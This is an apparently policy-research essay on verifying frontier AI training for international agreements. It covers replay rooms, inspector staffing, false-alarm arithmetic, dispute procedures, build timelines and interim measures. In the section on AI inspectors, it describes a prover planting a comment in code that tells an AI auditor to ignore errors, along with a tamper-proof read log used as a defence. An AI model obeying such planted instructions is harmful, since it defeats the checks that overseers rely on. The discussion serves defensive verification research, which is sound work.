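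Companies have a good reason to wait. The first to open its data centres would alone risk its secrets, with no promise from its competitors to slow down in return. The July request therefore makes sense, since only governments can require every developer to accept the same checks at the same time.

But developers could, on their own, commit to the code, data order and checkpoints of their current training runs by publishing only the hashes and keeping the files. With a random number added to each file before hashing, the hashes would reveal almost nothing, and storing even 10,000 checkpoints of a very large model would cost a tiny fraction of what the data centre did. If governments later reached an agreement, verifiers could test those runs. Doing this would also be better evidence that a company supports verification than only signing a letter.

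## Inspectors and disputed results

A replay room can produce a result without revealing the prover's secrets, but people still have to install and guard the equipment and decide what to do when a replay fails. Governments may struggle to hire enough people who can do this well, and even good inspectors may be unable to tell an accident from a violation.

### Who would do the work

Computers would run the replays. Cankaya wants as little manual inspection as possible, because there will be far too much to check by hand and because inspectors could leak secrets.

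An inspectorate would still need people who have trained large models, since they can best judge whether a rollback or an odd piece of code is plausible. It would also need engineers who know AI chips and network equipment, security specialists who can find an altered device, and officials who know what the treaty lets them demand. Hardly anyone has all of these skills, so inspectors would need to work in teams. Cankaya gives another reason for teams. The prover may want visitors from different backgrounds who watch each other.

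People who have trained frontier models are probably the hardest to recruit. Most work for the companies that inspectors would check, and those companies can usually pay more than a government. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo often have limited resources and see little of how developers build their models. Taylor (2026), who established the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the capacity to check AI systems is not keeping up with their capabilities. Cankaya also lists a shortage of people as one of the things holding back verification research. Amodo dates the start of the field to the month before GPT-3's release in 2020, so nobody has spent a long career in it.

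However, the technical skills exist, and some of the people who have them want verification to succeed. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July request for pacing tools. A former employee would know where a developer might hide something, but might also want to protect friends who still work there or hope to return.

Rivals have kept inspectors on each other's territory before. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah. However, recognising a missile in an X-ray is easier than working out why two sets of a trillion weights differ.

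### What a failed replay can mean

Suppose the replayed weights for segment 37 don't match the recorded ones. There are four main explanations:

| Cause | Second replay on other machines | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault during the replay | Matches | The second replay |
| Hardware fault during the original training | Same mismatch | Tracing the difference to one faulty operation |
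| Wrong declaration, such as an old software version after an update | Same mismatch | A match once the prover supplies the right version |
| Cheating | Same mismatch | A search for innocent causes that finds none, or a confession |

To trace a fault in the original training, the verifier needs fingerprints from inside the segment, like the ones ByteDance uses to find bugs. The prover must have committed to them during training. A cosmic ray that flips a bit initially changes one number in one operation, whereas a forger joining two different models has to change far more.

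A corrected declaration is convincing if the match has to be exact, because a false program would hardly ever reproduce a trillion recorded weights. But inspectors should count the corrections. Otherwise, a prover could declare a harmless version of every segment and admit the truth only about the ones the verifier picked.

Even when a replay succeeds, someone still has to judge whether the declared program breaks the rules. For example, they have to decide whether a set of biology questions teaches a model to cure diseases or to cause them. Baker and colleagues add that a model could meet every technical limit in an agreement and still be dangerous if the negotiators chose the wrong limits.

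### How often honest developers would fail

Let a be the chance that an honest segment fails its replay. If the verifier replays n segments of an honest run, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If one honest segment in 1,000 fails replay, 300 replays give a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance of catching a forgery rises with the number of replays in the same way, so a verifier who replays more segments to find smaller forgeries will also get more false alarms.

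The rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, the higher of which found up to about 30 per billion hours of a device's use. In the earlier example, a 14.4-minute segment on 20,000 chips takes 4,800 chip-hours, and the replay takes about the same. At that error rate, if every memory error changed the weights, about one segment in 3,500 would fail, and 300 replays would have an 8% chance of producing an alarm. The true failure rate could be lower, since chips correct many memory errors themselves, or higher, since chips sometimes miscalculate without a memory error and engineers make mistakes in their declarations.

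A verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before calling a run suspicious. The table assumes 300 replays, a forgery that covers 1% of the segments and, except in the last row, an honest failure rate of one in 1,000.

| The verifier calls a run suspicious if | Chance for an honest run | Chance for a forged run |
|---|---|---|
| Any segment fails | 26% | 95% |
| A segment fails twice, and all honest failures start in the replay room | 0.03% | 95% |
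| A segment fails twice, and half of honest failures start in the original training | 14% | 95% |
| At least two segments fail | 4% | 80% |
| At least three segments fail | 0.4% | 58% |
| Any segment fails under a wider tolerance | 3% | 78% |

A second replay takes very little computing, because the verifier repeats only the segments that failed. If the match has to be exact, it also misses no additional violations, because a false segment fails every time. If small differences are tolerated, a forgery near the limit might fail one replay and pass the next. If a false segment randomly failed only half of its replays, requiring two failures would reduce the chance of catching the forgery from 78% to 53%.

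Waiting for two different segments to fail raises the share of 1% forgeries that escape from 5% to 20%. A prover who joined two training runs in a single false segment would escape unless an honest segment also happened to fail. Replaying about 470 segments would restore the 95% chance of catching a 1% forgery, but it would double the chance of a false alarm to 8%.

The last row assumes that a wider tolerance makes honest failures ten times rarer but lets half of the false segments pass. The real numbers for frontier training are unknown. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in inference, where harmless numerical differences make it hard to recognise real faults. Its method compares the tokens a model generated with those a trusted copy predicts from the same random seed.

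With a 26% rate of false alarms, a single alarm would be very weak evidence of cheating. Suppose one run in 100 contains a 1% forgery. Among 10,000 runs, about 95 of the 100 forged ones would set off an alarm, but so would about 2,570 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only about 4% of the alarms would come from cheating. If all honest failures started in the replay room, a second replay would raise that share to about 97%. If half of them started in the original training, it would raise the share only to 6%. Inspectors therefore need a good way to trace hardware faults from the original training much more than they need extra replays.

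False alarms also determine how many specialists an inspectorate needs. If a state declares 50 runs a year and the verifier replays 300 segments of each, a failure rate of one in 1,000 produces about 15 alarms. If five specialists spent two weeks on each alarm, the work would fill about three full-time jobs. At one failure in 100, there would be 150 alarms and about 30 jobs, though tools like ByteDance's fingerprints could make each investigation much shorter. A government could match AI companies' salaries for this many specialists if it wanted to. The inspectorate would also need guards and technicians, but they are easier to find.

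### From a failed replay to an accusation

Cankaya wants the parties to test the system first, so they learn what typical false alarms look like, and to agree on a procedure that always ends in a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. Baker and colleagues describe some steps such a procedure could include, in order of increasing severity.

The verifier could begin by asking for clarification, which should be enough if the prover recorded the wrong software version. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission to handle such requests, an idea they take from studies of arms control. Experts from both sides would serve on it and work to preserve the agreement by clearing up doubts quickly.

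If the explanation isn't good enough, the verifier could investigate the suspicious part of the run more closely, for example by replaying all 100 segments from the day in question. This would take 1% of the computing used for the whole run. Nobody wants such an investigation, so the prover has a reason to keep careful records.

An investigation could go further by having the replay room report more than a pass or a fail, or by letting people examine the records directly, but either step would expose secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover's own employees examine the records first, and that the verifier's inspectors read the code only if that fails. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation.

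Baker and colleagues suggest a partial penalty for any cases that remain unclear, or a full penalty with some probability, so that a state can't combine many doubtful violations into a serious one. This could penalize honest states too. If investigators explained nine out of ten of the 15 yearly alarms in the example, an honest state would still face one or two penalties a year.

A dishonest verifier could abuse the procedure as well. If every failed replay gives it more access to the prover's secrets, it has a reason to make replays fail. The parties could guard against this by escalating only when the prover's own machines also find the mismatch. If the two sides' machines produced different results, investigators would examine the machines before asking to see more of the training.

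The prover might also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could make refusal a violation, which would stop a guilty state from stalling indefinitely. But a state may refuse even when it has no weapons to hide, as Iraq did when it kept inspectors out of Saddam Hussein's palaces. States are more likely to accept a rule against refusal if the treaty also limits the verifier's powers.

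### AI inspectors

An AI system could do some of the reading without a person seeing the secrets. Cankaya calls such systems inspector agents, and wants them because a verifier might have to screen millions of computations a day. In a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, a version of Anthropic's Claude examined measurements of chips' power, memory use and temperature. It judged whether the chips were training a model or running one, estimated the model's size, and listed the evidence it had used.

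Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a system that could examine declared code more directly. An AI auditor runs in a protected part of a computer and can open the prover's files. The verifier asks it questions, and a simple filter blocks every answer except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error". With four possible answers, each reply reveals at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at

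40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits

As with the replay verdicts, short secrets could still leak, so the prover would want a say in the questions.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code for 21 computer science papers. The auditor checked, for instance, whether the code did what the paper described, and it could tell a paper's own code from another paper's. A treaty inspector would face a harder task because the prover might write the code to mislead it.

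For example, the prover could plant a comment in a file that tells the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such instructions out, since the auditor has to read the files to judge them. The system therefore keeps a tamper-proof record of everything the auditor read, so that the prover can't deny the trick later. But the detailed record is encrypted with the prover's key. A court might make a company decrypt it, but couldn't easily force a rival state to do so.

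Another problem is that the protected computer's security depends on its manufacturer. Cankaya would keep the software but run it on several machines, each trusted by a different party. This works well for replay, where correct machines produce identical bits, but AI inspectors from different countries could honestly disagree about a program's purpose. Scher and Thiergart think an AI system trusted by both sides would be very useful for checking complicated rules, but that this depends on favourable developments in AI.

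False alarms would also be more common. If an inspector agent screened a million computations a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, people would have 1,000 false alarms to examine every day. Readers of Cankaya's draft objected that a cheater could wait until inspectors had learned to ignore warnings, and then cheat without needing to avoid detection. One of them added that a better procedure for handling alarms wouldn't solve this, because the detector's error rate limits what any investigator can conclude.

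This is a good argument against treating an AI inspector's opinion as proof of a violation. It is much weaker against exact replay, where honest failures should be rare and investigators can trace many of them. AI inspectors could still help choose which segments to replay, or find code that people should ask about.

### Practising before an agreement

Inspectors could gain experience before any treaty exists. In the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests, but they ratified it only in 1990, after agreeing on new ways to check compliance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiments with helping arms control agreements to progress.

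A similar experiment with replay wouldn't require any secrets. Engineers from both countries could train a published model together. One team would then plant forgeries, hardware faults and wrong declarations in the records, and another would try to tell them apart. If 3,000 honest segments all passed, the teams could be 95% confident that the honest failure rate was below about one in 1,000. The share of planted forgeries the second team caught would show how reliably replay exposes a false segment. Both rates might be worse for a frontier run, which uses more chips and more complicated software, but governments could negotiate using measurements rather than guesses.

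Panda and McKeon also propose an "expert verification exchange". They think people working on AI verification and people with nuclear experience need to talk more, because good technical work still has to become a diplomatic agreement and a lasting institution. A small programme already brings the two fields together. In *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy describes a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with the first group of an AI course for mid-career national security specialists. Exchanges like these could teach AI engineers about treaty procedure, but they are too short to teach a diplomat how to diagnose a failed training run, so the inspectorate would still have to hire engineers.

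IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly build technical capacity for verification, and that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. If governments followed this advice, American and Chinese inspectors could at least learn to use the same tools before they had to argue about a real mismatch.

### When leaders don't want to know

Even if inspectors correctly conclude that a state has cheated, political leaders may explain the evidence away. The AI Futures Project considers several ways its *AI 2040* plan could fail because people don't act on what working monitoring shows. For example, regulators might defer too much to the companies they oversee, or officials might underestimate a risk because they want their own project to succeed.

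Deterrence is only a partial answer, because the threat of exposure can discourage a government from deciding to cheat but doesn't stop an official from reading an unclear result in the most convenient way. The other side's leaders may also have reasons to ignore signs of cheating. If they accuse their rival in public, they have to respond, and they could lose an agreement they worked hard to get. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake and see a violation that isn't there, as American officials did over Iraq.

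The parties could leave less to their leaders' judgement by agreeing in advance on the consequences of a mismatch. Cankaya's design already shows both sides each verdict at the same moment, so neither can hide it. A treaty could also require large training runs to pause if every set of machines confirms a mismatch and the prover hasn't explained it within, say, 30 days. A leader who wanted to ignore the finding would then have to break the treaty openly. Governments would accept an automatic pause only if honest runs almost never triggered one, which is another reason to measure the false-alarm rate before negotiating the rule.

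## How long the infrastructure would take to build

Engineers have demonstrated many pieces of a replay system, but nobody has put them all together and let a rival attack the result. The last of the five objections is that AI may become too dangerous before anyone does. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

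That estimate covers only one year. Suppose, as an illustration, that the risk is r in every year without a slowdown. The chance that such an AI arrives before a verification system that takes T years to build is then

1 − (1 − r)ᵀ

If r is a third, the result is 18% for six months, 70% for three years and 98% for ten years. If r is 5%, it is 3%, 14% and 40%. So even people much less worried than Christiano should care whether the work takes months or years.

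### Estimates from weeks to ten years

The published estimates differ enormously, mostly because they measure different things. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) give one of the most specific in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029 if work had started when they published in June 2026.

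Their system would replace re-execution with cryptographic proofs. The developer commits to a description of the training in advance. Throughout the run, the developer's software hashes the intermediate results while separate equipment monitors the traffic between servers. The developer then produces proofs that the run started properly, that its steps followed the description and that it stayed within agreed rules. These proofs check the same 16- and 32-bit arithmetic that the chips performed and can keep the model's design secret.

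| Part of the system | Published time | What the time covers, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replay software | No firm estimate | Tests that catch code and data written to fool a replay |
| Network taps and their installation | Weeks or months (Cankaya) | Deploying a finished design made from existing parts |
| Secure processor added beside existing chips | Under two years (Scher and Thiergart) | Design and testing |
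| Secured replay clusters | No firm estimate | A room and computers that both sides accept |
| Red-teaming | No firm estimate | A complete system to attack |
| Cryptographic proofs of training | About 36 months (Peigné and colleagues) | A proof of concept |
| New chips designed for verification | Six to ten years (Peigné and colleagues) | A full development cycle |
| Inspecting body | Physical inspections could start at once (Scher and Thiergart) | Counting chips and installing cameras |

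The three rows without an estimate cover what replay depends on most. Baker and colleagues (2025) list all three as open problems and give no dates. Dates for some of them would be guesswork because they require discoveries, such as a test that defeats every way of fooling a replay, and a government can't schedule a discovery as it can the construction of a secure room.

Red-teaming, in which friendly attackers try to break a system, has no natural end either, and some of the other testing has a minimum length. Showing that fewer than one honest segment in 1,000 fails would require 3,000 successful replays. With 14.4-minute segments, these would take 30 days on a cluster as large as the one used for training, and more than eight years on one with a hundredth of the capacity. The testers could use smaller models, but then they would have to guess how the results would apply to a frontier run.

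An inspecting body could be set up faster if only two countries were involved. The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, a month after signing the INF Treaty, and inspections of missile sites began that July. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it. It would probably take longer to recruit people who understand frontier training than people who can measure missiles.

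### What the estimates assume

Cankaya's "weeks or months, not years" is a requirement rather than a forecast. It helps in choosing between designs and rules out any that need new AI chips. The period covers deployment, which starts once suppliers can make every part and engineers know how to connect them. The design in the draft has not reached that stage, and the draft does not yet address how to protect the equipment from sabotage between the factory and the data centre.

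The target looks reasonable for installation alone. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would make about 79,000 groups of 256. If a team could fit and check the taps for one group in a day, 500 teams would need about 160 days. Taps at the edges of data centres would take less work, and an agreement could start with the largest sites.

Scher and Thiergart's two-year estimate is for a device that sits beside an AI chip and can save snapshots of its memory, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They published it in November 2024, so the two years are over, and engineers still appear to be testing the components of such systems. The estimate was of how long the work would take if somebody did it, so the delay doesn't show that it was wrong. They also wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they examined would need years of research first.

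The 36 months lead only to a proof of concept, and Peigné and colleagues list 13 open problems that researchers would have to solve. The design is for the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights on every token. DeepSeek-V4 uses only a few of its experts for each token and was also trained with reinforcement learning, so a system for models like it would need more work.

Harack and colleagues expected computation in data centres to become verifiable after five years of serious effort, which seems the most accurate estimate for a complete system. A basic version could arrive sooner. But if rival states want to use replay on each other's frontier training runs, research and testing will probably take years and installation only months.

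### What engineers are testing now

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the summer of 2026, describes two practical projects. The first is Amodo's own pilot on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo's engineers are working separately on hashing network packets, analysing power use and wiping memory. The second is a testbed of H100 servers that the startup Lucid Computing runs inside a research cluster, where a government-funded red team attacks verification methods. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes.

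Lucid's arrangement is valuable because a company that sells a verification system benefits from easy tests. But the announcement included no results from either project, and neither is a trial of replaying a frontier training run between rivals. Amodo's pilot checks inference rather than training.

Researchers have a similar emphasis. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at the May workshop focused particularly on proving which version of a model is running, which is feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that recomputes a model's answers despite nondeterminism. The organisers listed evidence about training, such as how much computation a run used, as a direction for future research. Many of the approaches were not ready to deploy at scale, but the participants thought recent advances were making them technically feasible.

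One of those advances could change the comparison between replay and cryptographic proofs. Bing-Jyue Chen, of the University of Illinois, told the workshop that researchers had been closing the speed gap over the previous two years, and that real-time proofs of a frontier model's inference were increasingly plausible in the coming years. Cankaya sees such proofs as a backup plan that could replace the replay room once they mature. Governments that build replay rooms might need them for only a few years, but they can't safely wait for the proofs to mature.

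All of this is the work of "a small group of engineers" (Perrigo, 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*). In May, Amodo, Lucid and the research organisation RAND were still hiring people to build prototypes. The present pace is therefore a poor guide to how fast a well-funded government programme could build the infrastructure. With more money, several teams could work on taps, replay software and secure rooms at the same time, although they would still have to test the parts together at the end.

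### Starting before there is an agreement

Amodo points to Project Vela as an example of what such a programme can achieve. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, began Vela in 1959 to improve the detection of nuclear tests, while talks on a test ban were under way. Part of the money went to seismology, and by the late 1960s Vela had helped to build a worldwide network of more than 100 standardised seismic stations. Vela also paid for satellites that could detect explosions in space.

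| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1959 | ARPA begins Project Vela |
| August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| October 1963 | The first Vela satellites go into orbit, about a week after the ban takes effect |
| 1974 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign a limit on the size of underground tests |
| 1996 | A treaty banning all nuclear tests opens for signature |

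If the United States had waited for a treaty before starting on the satellites, they would have arrived years later. The three governments also banned the tests they could already detect well enough and left underground tests for later, rather than waiting for seismologists to solve the hardest problem.

The 37 years between the first and last rows include political and procedural disputes as well as engineering. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, argues that nuclear agreements happened largely because of technology, and that adversaries could not have made them until the means of verification existed. But the test-ban talks that Daley describes broke down over procedures as well as seismology. Panda and McKeon think politics was a larger obstacle than technology, but they still urge people to prepare the technical work now, however unlikely a political opportunity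 seems.

Governments can change their minds faster than engineers can build verification infrastructure. Baker and colleagues suggest that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near-disaster, could lead to quick cooperation, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was signed less than ten months after that crisis. If a similar shock happened next year, negotiators would have to work with whatever infrastructure was ready.

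Leading figures at AI companies have asked for an early start too. Fortune (2026) reported that their July letter also called for international coordination in building the tools. Coordination would help to keep one side from finishing a system that the other refuses to trust.

Early work could become obsolete, a risk that Vela's seismologists didn't face. An earthquake in 1970 produced the same kinds of waves as one in 1960, but developers change their chips, networks and training methods every year or two. A tap for optical cables would be of little use in a rack that has switched to copper. Commitments, sampling rules and procedures for handling a mismatch are among the parts most likely to last, because they depend least on a particular chip.

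### Audited reports as a first step

Companies could begin with something much cruder than replay. Lifland proposes that frontier developers regularly report how they divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and making AI more capable, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues that almost every rule for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, depends on this kind of accounting. Without it, a company could break the rule on computers that the auditors weren't watching.

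To produce the reports Larsen and Dean describe, a company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. It would also record the code and data for research jobs, and the model and number of tokens for inference. AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs into those that could improve capabilities and those that couldn't. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. In one example, a company that is slowing down devotes 20% of its computing power to capabilities and 51% to serving customers, while one that isn't slowing down devotes 66% to capabilities.

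Logging is mostly bookkeeping, so companies could start it long before a replay cluster was ready. It would also give them practice at keeping the records that a declared run needs.

But the reports can't replace replay in an agreement between rivals. Larsen and Dean themselves argue that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities might be using 21%. That error could be acceptable if the aim is to slow an industry down, but it would be far too large for a treaty that limits each training run. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, 6% is 12,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for compute accounting, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the upper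 limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in less than two and a half days.

### How much time AI could save

Rapid AI progress leaves less time to build the infrastructure, but it could also speed up the work. One of the slowest ways to secure a program is formal verification, in which engineers write a mathematical proof that the program has a certain property and a computer checks every step. Doing this for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this labor by writing the proofs.

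Adam Chlipala of MIT said at the *AViD Workshop 2026* that cheaper formal verification could play a major part in eliminating vulnerabilities. Formal verification suits replay well because the most sensitive programs in Cankaya's design are small ones that hash data, compare results and control what leaves the room. Each government could check the proofs on its own computers, so neither would have to trust the AI that wrote them.

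People from both sides would still have to agree on what to prove. A proof that a program can never crash with a memory error, for example, would be useful, but it would fall far short of proving that a replay room leaks no secrets. Even a perfect proof about software would not reveal a sabotaged chip.

The total saving depends on how much of the project is work that AI can do. If AI makes a share s of a project a times faster, and none of the rest can happen in parallel, a project that would have taken T months takes

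T × (1 − s + s/a)

Suppose three-quarters of a 36-month project is research and programming, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project would then take about 12 months. Even if AI did the research and programming instantly, it would still take nine months to finish the rest.

Those nine months would include the work that AI can't speed up much. Builders have to secure the rooms, and governments have to vet the guards. Factories have to make the equipment, and inspectors have to take samples of it apart. The speed of the chips determines how long full-scale test runs take. AI might shorten the time it takes to design a new chip, but someone would still have to manufacture millions of them and replace the old ones. Legislatures and negotiators would also be slow, even with better software.

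AI would help attackers as well. A red team that had failed to break the system in the spring might succeed in the autumn with a better model, so testing would have to continue for as long as the agreement lasted.

### What an agreement could rely on in the meantime

Governments could sign an agreement before replay was ready if they phased in the rules as the verification tools became ready. Scher and Thiergart stress that greater access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install security cameras to check that none left. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would also need relatively little preparation, though they can't say how effective these would be. A secret project with a few loyal employees might well escape notice.

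| Stage | What the parties could rely on | Rule it could support |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Chip counts, cameras, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work | Shutting down large data centres, or allowing only a few to run |
| Once taps and bandwidth limits are in place | The above, plus checks on inference | A halt to training, with approved models still running |
| Once red teams have tested replay at full scale | All of the above, plus replay | Training within agreed limits |

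The first stage would be the hardest on companies and the most intrusive, because inspectors would need more access than they would with better equipment. States may refuse that access to protect unrelated secrets, as the history of nuclear inspections shows. They might accept it for a year or two if they could see that tools to make it unnecessary were being developed.

If the parties allowed some training during the first two stages, they could require developers to commit to the records and keep every checkpoint. Verifiers could then replay those runs once the replay system was ready. This would deter a government that feared exposure in 2029, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using a dangerous model in 2027.

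The agreement would also need a rule for what happens if the tools are late. If training may continue until replay works, a state that wants to keep training has a reason to delay the tests. If large runs must wait until inspectors have successfully replayed a trial run of the same size, that state has a reason to help finish the system. The second rule is safer, but governments would find it much harder to accept without knowing how long the wait would be.
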